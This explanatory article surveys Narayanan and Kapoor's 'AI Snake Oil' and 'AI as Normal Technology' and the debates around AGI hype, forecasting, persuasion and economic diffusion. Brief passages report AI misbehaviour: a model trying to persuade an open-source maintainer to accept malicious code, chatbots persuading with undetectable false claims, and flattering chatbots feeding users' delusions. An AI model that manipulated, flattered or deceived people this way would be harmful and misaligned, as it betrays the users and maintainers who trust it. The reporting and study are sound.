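# Narayanan and Kapoor on AGI hype: "AI Snake Oil" and "AI as Normal Technology"

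## What does "AI Snake Oil" argue, and whose interests does AI hype serve?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published the book *AI Snake Oil* in September 2024 and a long essay, "AI as Normal Technology," in April 2025. Their newsletter was first named after the book and is now named after the essay. They argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses across most of the economy like electricity and the internet, and that much of the talk around it misleads people about its present abilities and its future.

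Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do most or all economically valuable or cognitive work, though definitions vary. Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything. Many people in AI safety expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, so they worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system act as its developer or user intends. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual conception of superintelligence is incoherent. Their own work started with hiring software.

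### One word for several technologies

The book grew out of a talk Narayanan gave at MIT in November 2019, according to Hulette's *How to Recognize AI Snake Oil* (2021). In his slides, *How to recognize AI snake oil*, Narayanan sorted AI applications into three groups. Perception, such as face recognition and speech-to-text, had made rapid and genuine progress. Automated judgment, such as spam filtering and hate-speech detection, was imperfect but improving. He called the prediction of social outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, "fundamentally dubious." He described one product, which claimed to assess job candidates from a 30-second video, as "essentially an elaborate random number generator."

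The slides went viral, and within two days Narayanan had 40 to 50 invitations to turn them into an article or a book. He held off because he did not think he understood the subject well enough, as he and Kapoor recall in AI as Normal Technology's *Introducing the AI Snake Oil book project*. Kapoor, who had built content-moderation AI at Facebook, then took a course on the limits of prediction that Narayanan taught with the sociologist Matthew Salganik. Almost every attempt they studied to predict the social world had run into strong limits. The exception was a set of papers by political scientists reporting that AI far outperformed older methods at predicting civil wars. Narayanan and Kapoor found errors in every paper that claimed this. Once they corrected them, AI did no better than twenty-year-old methods.

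The book defines AI snake oil as AI that does not and cannot work as advertised. *Nature* named it one of its ten best books of 2024, and Bloomberg and Forbes also listed it, as the authors note in AI as Normal Technology's *Start reading the AI Snake Oil book online*.

The central analogy in *AI Snake Oil* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) is a world whose only word for bicycles, trucks and spacecraft is "vehicle." People there argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment, but one side means bikes and the other means trucks. After a breakthrough in rocketry, they call car dealers to ask about faster models. Narayanan and Kapoor think "AI" is a similarly broad word. Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, produces text, images, code or other content. Predictive AI forecasts a person's future behaviour or outcomes to inform decisions about them, such as whether to grant bail or a loan. The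 two work and fail in largely different ways, so the success of chatbots is no reason to trust a bail algorithm.

Narayanan and Kapoor call progress in generative AI "genuine and remarkable," though they find the products immature and unreliable. They reserve the label "snake oil" for predictive AI. Narayanan told Matsakis (2023), in *The Princeton researchers calling out ‘AI snake oil’*, that snake oil is AI that does not work at all, whereas generative AI sometimes falls short of its hype. He also told Princeton Engineering's *‘AI Snake Oil’* interviewer that he thinks predictive AI has by far the greater effect on people's lives. In one case from the book, an algorithm estimated that an 85-year-old patient would be ready to leave care in seventeen days. After seventeen days, she was in severe pain and could not push a walker without help, but her insurance payments stopped.

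### The Fragile Families Challenge

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the idea that such failures come from poor data or clumsy models and that better ones will fix them. Their main evidence is a scientific contest from 2017. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020), which Narayanan co-authored, reported the results.

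The data came from a study that had followed thousands of children born in large US cities around the year 2000. Researchers interviewed parents, teachers and the children themselves, and tested and measured the children at home. The organisers gave contestants 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering birth to age nine. They also released six outcomes from age fifteen for half of the families, and the task was to predict the same outcomes for the other half. The outcomes were the child's grades and grit, eviction, material hardship, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. Valid entries came from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning.

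The organisers scored entries by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's squared error to the squared error of guessing the training average for every family. A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0. Narayanan says in his slides that most people intuitively expect a score between 0.5 and 0.8. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes.

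The organisers also ran a simple baseline regression with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. It did only slightly worse than the best entries and beat many of the others. Even the two most divergent entries' predictions were closer to each other than the best entry's were to the truth, so the choice of method probably wasn't the problem.

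Salganik and colleagues caution that they tested six outcomes in one setting, and that predictability may differ with other data and other groups. The contestants had no genetic or geographic information, and their methods are now nine years old. Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger claim in the book. In a passage quoted in Science News' review, *A new book tackles AI hype*, they write that predictive AI "will likely never work, because of the inherent difficulties in predicting human behavior." A layoff or a lottery win, for example, can upend a life without warning. Of three defendants with identical records, one may be remorseful, one may have been wrongly arrested and one may be eager to reoffend, and no database distinguishes them. These reasons make a ceiling on accuracy plausible, but they don't establish how high it is.

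A judge without a risk score still has to guess who will reoffend, and Narayanan acknowledges in his notes to the slides that simple formulas often predict better than experienced experts. His 2019 conclusion was narrower than the book's. He argued that AI is not substantially better at predicting social outcomes than manual scoring with a few features. He cited COMPAS, a tool that courts use to predict reoffending, which was about 65% accurate with 137 features, while a formula using only age and number of prior offences was about 67% accurate. The narrower claim fits the evidence well, and it still damages the case of anyone selling more complicated tools.

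### Who spreads the hype

People keep buying the complicated version even if it is no better, and Narayanan and Kapoor spread the blame widely in *A sneak peek into the book*, a preview of their argument in AI as Normal Technology. Companies need not publish peer-reviewed evidence, and neither investors nor customers inspect their claims very closely. Because "AI" has no precise definition, a vendor of hiring software can also benefit from the prestige of systems that do work.

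Researchers also have incentives to overclaim. The preview cites a check of 400 papers from leading AI conferences, none of which documented its methods fully enough for an independent team to verify the result. It also counts at least 17 scientific fields in which misuse of AI methods had led to errors. Journalists in shrinking newsrooms rewrite press releases and add a quote. Readers then treat AI as a humanlike agent and overestimate how well they understand it. Prominent scientists add to the hype too. In 2016 the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, but six years later AI had not come close to replacing them.

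Narayanan and Kapoor say these groups can "collude" without meaning to. Demand also matters. Reviewing the pair's work in Jotwell in June 2026, the legal scholar Paul Ohm highlights their account of "broken" institutions, short of money and technical staff, that buy overhyped tools from opportunistic vendors. Ohm calls *AI Snake Oil* "two books in one" and notes that Narayanan and Kapoor do not seem to regard the makers of large language models as snake oil sellers.

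### Do AGI claims serve the labs?

When Narayanan spoke of "enormous commercial interests" in 2019, he meant interests in hiding the failure of social prediction. He and Kapoor have not gone as far as claiming in their writing that AGI is a sales pitch.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Narayanan and Kapoor responded that month in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They called the letter "criti-hype," criticism that inflates the power of the thing it criticises, and said it helped companies "by portraying them as creators of otherworldly tools." In a tweet quoted by Techdirt, Narayanan called the letter's concerns "valid long-term concerns" but said they had been "repeatedly strategically deployed to divert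 attention from present harms." He did not say who had deployed them. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan's *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published that May, argued that the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor make their most direct statement on this in *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 AI Snake Oil essay mainly about why reaching AGI would change little by itself. They write that AI company leaders have "enormous incentives" to declare some near-future system to be AGI. They say that "perhaps" part of the companies' valuation rests on the promise of AGI, and that a reputation for leadership could help with market share, revenue and hiring. They do not say in the essay that the leaders disbelieve their own forecasts. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, more bluntly describes AGI in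 *The AGI Mythology* as a term that companies like OpenAI made "central to their marketing efforts."

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft allows a test of the incentive claim, because for several years money depended on the meaning of "AGI." Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traced the clause through OpenAI's own posts. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies," with Microsoft as the preferred partner. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft's commercial rights to its technology would lapse. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work," which is hard to apply in a contract dispute. In December 2024 The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the two companies had set a financial threshold for AGI. OpenAI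 would reach it when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They named no panel members and published no criteria, which The Decoder criticized in *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin*. Two months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI "not a super useful term." On 27 April 2026, OpenAI announced that its revenue-share payments to Microsoft would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress." Willison took this to be the end of the AGI clause.

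The episode supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the main point. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, and a definition based on profit has very little to do with what an AI can do. But Microsoft stood to lose from the same declaration, so there were commercial interests on both sides, and the two companies eventually negotiated the term out of the deal without OpenAI ever having used it. The incentives Narayanan and Kapoor listed, including valuation and talent, do not depend on the contract and outlasted it.

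### What an interest shows

People who fear advanced AI dispute the claim that their warnings are marketing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long argued against building smarter-than-human AI, respond to it in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It. They and others were warning about such systems years before today's labs existed, and they told Altman and Elon Musk that founding OpenAI seemed foolish. They also point out that Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in 2015, but left that threat out when he listed his concerns to Congress in 2023. That omission would be odd if he were using the threat to promote AI. The journalist Garrison Lovely adds, in Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, that the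 heads of Microsoft and Meta have dismissed such fears.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that these worries have a long history. Kapoor's complaint to Matsakis was about philanthropic money. He said that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, had spent over $200 million on existential risk from AI in about five years, and that this influenced who went into the field. So some of the people who worry about AI have incentives too, though grants are a poor explanation for warnings that came before them.

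Lab employees' fears are harder to explain as marketing. Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They told her that many employees of the two companies no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. Some want training to stop altogether, and some fear that executives will choose profits over safety. The sources are anonymous, and calling a model "too powerful to release" flatters its maker. But a company can't sell a model it doesn't release, and employees who call for an end to training are arguing against their employer's business. Anthropic replied that it may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us," and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases.

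Someone's stake in a claim affects how much weight their testimony deserves. If a chief executive would predict AGI whether or not it was coming, the prediction is almost no evidence either way and should leave our beliefs about where they were. Testimony against interest deserves more weight, but it can still be mistaken, as can testimony from people with no stake. Narayanan told Matsakis in 2023 that scaling up models had "already basically stopped yielding dividends," and progress since then has counted against that judgement. Some claims can be checked without relying on testimony. Mills mentions that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and a proof is right or wrong whoever profits from it. Arguments about AGI also have to be judged on their merits.

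### From "snake oil" to "normal technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor attempt those arguments in "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published in April 2025 with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use "normal technology" in three senses. They describe current AI as a tool. They predict that it will remain one for the foreseeable future, with economic effects that take decades to spread. And they prescribe that people can and should stay in control of it, mostly by building resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt.

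The word "normal" has caused a lot of confusion. When Narayanan and Kapoor renamed their newsletter AI as Normal Technology in September 2025, they explained that they do not mean mundane or predictable. Electricity was normal in their sense, and it transformed factories. They cite AI companions, and the delusions that flattering chatbots seem to feed in some users, as effects that surprised most observers. They say "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but it would not have signalled their opposition to treating AI as an exception to history. They are expanding the essay into a book, planned for 2027.

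Audrey Watters (2026), a critic of education technology, thinks the word "normal" concedes too much. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk she gave that November, she asks what changed between "snake oil" and "normal." In her view, AI still does not work as advertised, so perhaps people have got used to the fraud. She thinks "normal" implies that technology always moves in one direction, called progress. Drawing on the historian David Noble, she argues that the interests of owners and governments set that direction, and that people stop asking who chose it when they call the result normal.

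Part of Watters's criticism is mistaken. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly reject the idea that technology determines its own course, and they never called generative AI as a whole snake oil. Their subject is mostly what changed. Narayanan told VentureBeat, in *Princeton University AI Snake Oil professors say generative AI hype has spiraled*, that his early talks were almost entirely about predictive AI and that the rise of chatbots made the pair refocus the book. But Watters's point about power is harder to dismiss, because Ohm, who likes the phrase, makes a similar one. In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that they are "not okay" with letting the people who now run the industry decide where AI goes. Ohm finds less of this fervour in their later essays, which centre on milder measures such as research funding and early warning systems.

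An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, objects from the opposite side. It cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee that chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to AI systems. That sounds a lot like AGI, and the post questions whether "normal" is a fair word for it.

The main rival to "AI as Normal Technology" is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Eli Lifland and others published two weeks earlier, in which AI that automates AI research soon leads to superintelligence. Many readers have looked for a middle position, but Narayanan and Kapoor advise against it because the two views rest on different accounts of how technology changes society. They say that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong "wholesale."

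## Would AGI or superintelligence mark a turning point?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep improving and think it could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, but they do not expect a moment when everything changes. In the AI Snake Oil essay *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that if a company declared that it had built AGI, the news would give businesses, governments and safety researchers no reason to change their plans.

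### AGI and the atomic bomb

Narayanan and Kapoor think the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort to build an atomic bomb, is a bad model for the race to AGI, though people often compare the two. They consider the bomb a real milestone because its explosion left no doubt that it worked, and because it had an immediate effect, helping to end the Second World War and then reordering world politics. They don't expect AGI to be as unmistakable or to have such an immediate effect. In their view, no particular level of capability has special significance, and a new system changes the economy only as firms learn to use it, which takes decades.

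Narayanan and Kapoor take an example from OpenAI's o3 model, which had just launched when they wrote. OpenAI had trained o3 to search the web and use other software tools while reasoning. The economist Tyler Cowen said that if you know AGI when you see it, he had seen it. Others thought the improvement was marginal. Narayanan and Kapoor ask the reader to imagine a far more competent system with the same design, which could find any page on the web and run any code it found there. If someone asked it to play chess, it would download a chess engine and play at a superhuman level. It would arguably meet some definitions of AGI, but it could not learn a new skill from experience unless its developers retrained it, and it would probably fail badly at many real-world tasks.

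Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people disagreed about o3 because they had different kinds of work in mind. The gap between a general ability and a reliable product varies enormously by field. As of May 2025, nobody had released a useful AI agent for booking travel, a task most people find trivial.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a better definition of AGI would not settle the matter, because people care about AGI for its effects on the world, while a definition has to describe the system itself. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, which is about effects, and no laboratory test could show that a system meets that definition. For instance, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. Some researchers would rather ask whether a system truly understands the world,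 but nobody knows how to observe that. Most definitions therefore use test scores, which developers can raise without making a system more useful. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people could recognise AGI only after seeing its effects as its use spread.

This argument works well against anyone who plans to announce AGI on a particular day or wants to win a race to it. But it doesn't show that the change will be slow. The Industrial Revolution was a turning point even though nobody can name the day it began. To rule out a fast transformation, Narayanan and Kapoor need a separate argument about how much work it takes to turn a capable model into a useful product.

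### The ladder of generality

They make that argument in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, which describes the history of computing as a ladder. Each higher rung reduces the effort needed to get a computer to do a new task and increases the number of tasks a given amount of effort can cover. Programmers once had to devise the logic for every task, but machine learning let them collect training examples instead. Large language models then made a translation app almost trivial to build. One might extrapolate to a top rung where one system does everything and nobody has to build applications.

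Narayanan and Kapoor think this holds only where developers can simulate the task or mistakes do little harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology let them drive in more realistic conditions and so collect better data, but this took over two decades because safety limited how far developers could scale up each round. In other fields the obstacle is knowledge that nobody has written down, which an AI may have to pick up separately in each organisation. Even a very general model needs other software around it. Social media companies use increasingly general models to recommend posts, but the rest of the product can still take about a million lines of code.

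In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two sources of delay: developers have to wait for real-world failures to learn from, and people may not want to be guinea pigs in the meantime.

Scott Alexander and other *AI 2027* co-authors replied in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. So they think the two decades spent developing self-driving cars show how poorly today's AI learns from data. They see no reason for that to last, or for AI's efficiency to stop at the human level. They also think a sufficiently efficient AI could learn a lot about society from ChatGPT's few hundred million conversations a day.

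The driving example seriously weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because part of the delay they attribute to the outside world turns out to come from the learner's own limits. But as Narayanan (2026) points out in *What will be left for us to work on?*, better learning would help much less with a drug trial, which often needs thousands of patients and takes 10 to 15 years. A brilliant researcher might pick better drugs to test, but would still have to wait to see what happened to the patients. The speed limit looks firm in medicine but much weaker wherever AI can learn from records or simulations.

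### Capability, power and tools

Narayanan and Kapoor would like to drop the word "superintelligence" and talk about capability and power instead. They define capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, and power as the ability to modify one's environment. They think Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, conflates the two when he defines "powerful AI." His definition includes proving unsolved theorems, which is a capability, along with ordering materials and giving directions to humans, which are powers that people can grant or withhold. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. They think people should focus on stopping capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power, whereas those who fear superintelligence expect that to fail and rely on alignment instead.

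Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the familiar chart that places mice, chimpanzees, humans and future AI along one line of intelligence. Modern humans differ very little biologically from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think the fair comparison is between AI acting alone and people using AI. They concede that chess is an exception, because a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. But they attribute this to the machine's speed, which they consider irrelevant in most areas of life.

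Alexander and his co-authors answer with a half-serious 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the same style of argument to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. It is hard to say whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, or whether a hot-air balloon is if you go by weight, but a jumbo jet clearly is. Nobody can say whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein either, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew. Alexander and his co-authors accept that some tasks have a ceiling on performance, but they see no reason to put it at the human level. Forecasting, for example, improved when the political scientist Philip Tetlock identified "superforecasters" with exceptional records, and again when websites began combining many people's predictions effectively. Someone who had declared a ceiling in 1980 would have put it at the level of professional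 pundits.

In their September 2025 rejoinder in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor objected mainly to a passage about evolution. Alexander had written that the African savanna put no particular pressure on humans to become perfect forecasters. They replied that this assumes the biological view of human ability, which they had carefully rejected. They said they never meant that the ceiling on human ability is permanently fixed, because better polling and training improve forecasts, and advances in AI can improve human performance too.

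Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the savanna, but most of Alexander's examples concern better methods and tools, which is the kind of improvement they say matters. Their preferred comparison, between AI alone and people working with AI, also can't show whether human judgement still has any value, because AI can never beat a team that is free to copy it. People who add something to the AI's work beat the AI alone, and those who add nothing, as in chess, can copy its answers and tie.

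Narayanan and Kapoor's two concrete predictions are more useful because they compare AI with humans who have only simple tools. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest." They argue that chance plays a large part in both tasks and that human performance is already close to the best possible.

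### Forecasting

The latest comparison of AI with expert forecasters is the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. Some ForecastBench questions are generated automatically from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. Others come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and often require judgement about one-off events. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. The overall accuracy of this system, and of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, was statistically indistinguishable from that of the superforecasters. On the market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before.

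The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it covers the period since then with a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time. The forecasting company Good Judgment complains in its response, *Not So Fast*, that improving machines are being compared with a "frozen human baseline." The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

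On the forecasting website Metaculus, professionals outscored bots in four consecutive quarterly contests up to mid-2025, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that by May 2026 AI was approaching the accuracy of the combined forecast of all Metaculus users but remained far behind the professionals.

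On ForecastBench's market questions, entrants receive the current market price before they forecast. The pseudonymous Dominus (2026) found in *The copier line* that, of the entrants with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than they would have by copying that price. After a correction for the number of tests, none of them, including Cassi and the superforecasters, reliably beat it. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect roughly this result if good forecasters were already near a ceiling, though a test this noisy could also miss a modest advantage.

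The prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting has held so far, since the best results are closer to a tie. But AI has been catching up quickly, and now that it is close to tying superforecasters, even a modest further improvement could make the prediction false.

### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. AI moved opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. It beat professional fundraisers by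 5.9 points.

Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap, but when the researchers held the AI to human typing speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. Speed seems to be what won here, in one of the two areas Narayanan and Kapoor picked themselves, which is awkward for their claim that speed rarely matters outside games like chess.

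But changing your mind about a policy requires no sacrifice, and their prediction concerns action against self-interest. The fourth experiment came closer to testing that. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with a conversation about something else, AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7. Narayanan and Kapoor had already explained in April 2025, when discussing an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus, that they would not count this sort of result because people often donate to charity voluntarily.

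Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied a more natural setting by randomly assigning 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. It moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees no evidence of superhuman persuasion outside studies. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they contacted their participants again after five to ten months.

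Neither experiment measured whether people acted against their own interests, so the prediction remains untested. It may be hard to test, since no ethics board would let researchers persuade people to ruin themselves. Researchers may have to rely on real incidents instead. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that, during a cybersecurity test, tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. This case is relevant, but one attempt can't show that AI is better than a human con artist at persuading people to act against their interests.

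The restriction to self-interest also makes the prediction less reassuring than it sounds. A political campaign can win without asking anyone to act against their interests, and fraud victims usually believe they are acting in their own interest. A persuader whose false claims are as convincing as its true ones would be well suited to fraud.

### Recursive self-improvement

Most of this could become irrelevant if AI begins recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up the development of the next. The AI Futures Project expects this to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems that overturn every claim about what AI cannot do. Alexander and his co-authors call recursive self-improvement their key disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, and were surprised that the pair treated it as a side issue.

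In the Knight essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that self-improvement might bring "unbounded speedups in methods," but that a gradual increase in automation was more likely. They worried that AI researchers crowd around popular ideas. The field sidelined neural networks for decades, and one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of the past decade. Alexander and his co-authors reply that they don't predict a sudden jump either. They write that the face of Mount Everest is continuous too, but "you still wouldn't want to ski down it," meaning that continuous progress can still be dangerous.

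In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said that self-improvement was not a crux for them. They thought the field was "nowhere close" to it, and that even if achieved it would not lead to superintelligence, because an AI cannot remove external bottlenecks by improving its own design. In a footnote they added that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if self-improvement was achieved.

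In his July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, Narayanan made the point in that footnote part of his main claim. He said the normal technology framework was correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity," and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. He also said that recursive self-improvement was achievable in the lab, a very different assessment from "nowhere close."

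Narayanan still wasn't very worried about recursive self-improvement. He argued that recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence are separate ideas, and that none implies any of the others. Recursive self-improvement covers a wide range. At one end, a model proposes small changes to its own design and keeps the ones that work. He called this "glorified hyperparameter search." Hyperparameter search is the automated tuning of settings that researchers have done for years. At the other end, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people whose ideas feed into the field. Narayanan expects AI to get much better at tasks with checkable answers, such as making models faster and cheaper. He expects creativity and judgement to lag because nobody knows how to test them well.

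There is some tension in this position. If the important bottlenecks are external, it is hard to see why AI self-improvement in a laboratory would make the framework stop applying. If it could, the speed of AI research matters a great deal, though Narayanan and Kapoor have usually told people not to worry about it.

Narayanan is nonetheless trying to measure how well AI can do such research. In the keynote, he described a project in which his team gives AI agents a few thousand dollars and a machine-learning problem. Other researchers have written a paper about the problem, but the paper isn't public yet, so the agents can't look up the answer. People who have thought about the problem for months judge the results. The team picks somewhat open-ended problems so that the agents have to show judgement and creativity.

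### If strong AGI arrived anyway

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor joined three *AI 2027* authors and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini in a statement on what they think would follow from AGI, published in Asterisk as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They define "strong AGI" as something like "humans in the cloud": systems that learn, adapt, work autonomously and cooperate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything faster and more cheaply.

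*AI 2027* broadly agrees that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. Until then, people will move to other tasks as AI takes over some of their work, and the parts of research that AI can't yet automate will hold up the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade, "things would not be normal at all." They usually reassure people about work by saying that workers adapt and find new tasks, but strong AGI would by definition be better than people at doing that too. They accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful.

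Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AGI or superintelligence to mark a turning point. They think nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory by scaling up language models, because it would need long contact with the real world. They expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. By contrast, three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. If strong AGI came more gradually, Narayanan and Kapoor think their framework could still help along the way, though they consider strong AGI itself too distant to plan for.

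So the claim that AGI is not a milestone applies to weaker systems that companies might call AGI. Both sides think that strong AGI within a decade would be a turning point, and that a secret burst of self-improvement on the way there could be catastrophic. They want AI companies to publish their capability trends and safety incidents, and governments to watch for signs of such a burst.

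## How fast will AI change the economy?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, even if AI research speeds up enormously. A new model raises productivity only after somebody builds a product with it, people learn to use the product, and organisations rearrange their work around it. Better models shorten some of these steps much more than others.

### Four stages

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay adapts a classic theory of how innovations spread. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products that use them. Adoption is the decision of a person or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads, and it can require new laws, new norms and differently organised firms. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay,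 gives an example, a measure and some speed limits for each stage:

| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Uplift studies, which test how much a tool helps professionals | Capable models are still unreliable |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
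| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A delay at one stage can hold up the others. Slow adoption can delay innovation, for instance, because developers need to learn from real use, as they did over two decades with self-driving cars.

On invention, Narayanan and Kapoor cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed over a billion citations in 241 subjects and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. Narayanan and Kapoor's economic argument doesn't depend on this finding, because they would expect the later stages to stay slow however fast invention became.

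### Risk scores and sepsis

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. *Against Predictive Optimization*, an earlier paper they wrote with co-authors, lists about 50 uses of predictive AI, such as criminal risk scores and predictions of child maltreatment. Most of these systems still used decades-old statistical techniques, usually regression on a small set of hand-picked variables. Few used more complex methods, and none used transformers.

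Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason for AI's slow adoption, because complex models fail in ways that testing doesn't catch. Their example is a tool the health-records company Epic built to warn hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Its training data included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis. The model could therefore score well in testing by flagging patients whose doctors had already recognized the illness, but a warning is only useful before a doctor has recognized it and prescribed antibiotics.

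Regulation also makes the adoption of AI more cautious. The US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices, and the EU AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will generally continue to spread slowly in high-consequence work, and they want governments to regulate new dangerous uses as they appear. For example, after automated trading apparently contributed to the stock market's "Flash Crash" of 2010, new rules introduced circuit breakers that halt trading.

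Neither piece of evidence is as strong as it looks. Narayanan has himself argued that complicated models are barely better than simple ones at predicting what people will do. If so, courts may have kept using regression because they had little to gain by replacing it, and we can't infer how long they would wait to adopt a tool that worked. Epic's model is a good reason for caution, but hospitals did use it, so the case is also an example of institutions being too careless.

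### The dynamo

Narayanan and Kapoor take their historical evidence from electricity. The economic historian Paul David found that electric dynamos had no visible effect on productivity until nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station. Factory owners gained little at first from switching to electric power. The large gains came when they redesigned the whole building around the production line. They also had to reorganise the work, give workers more autonomy, and change how they hired and trained people. Nobody knew in advance how to do this, so firms in many industries had to experiment.

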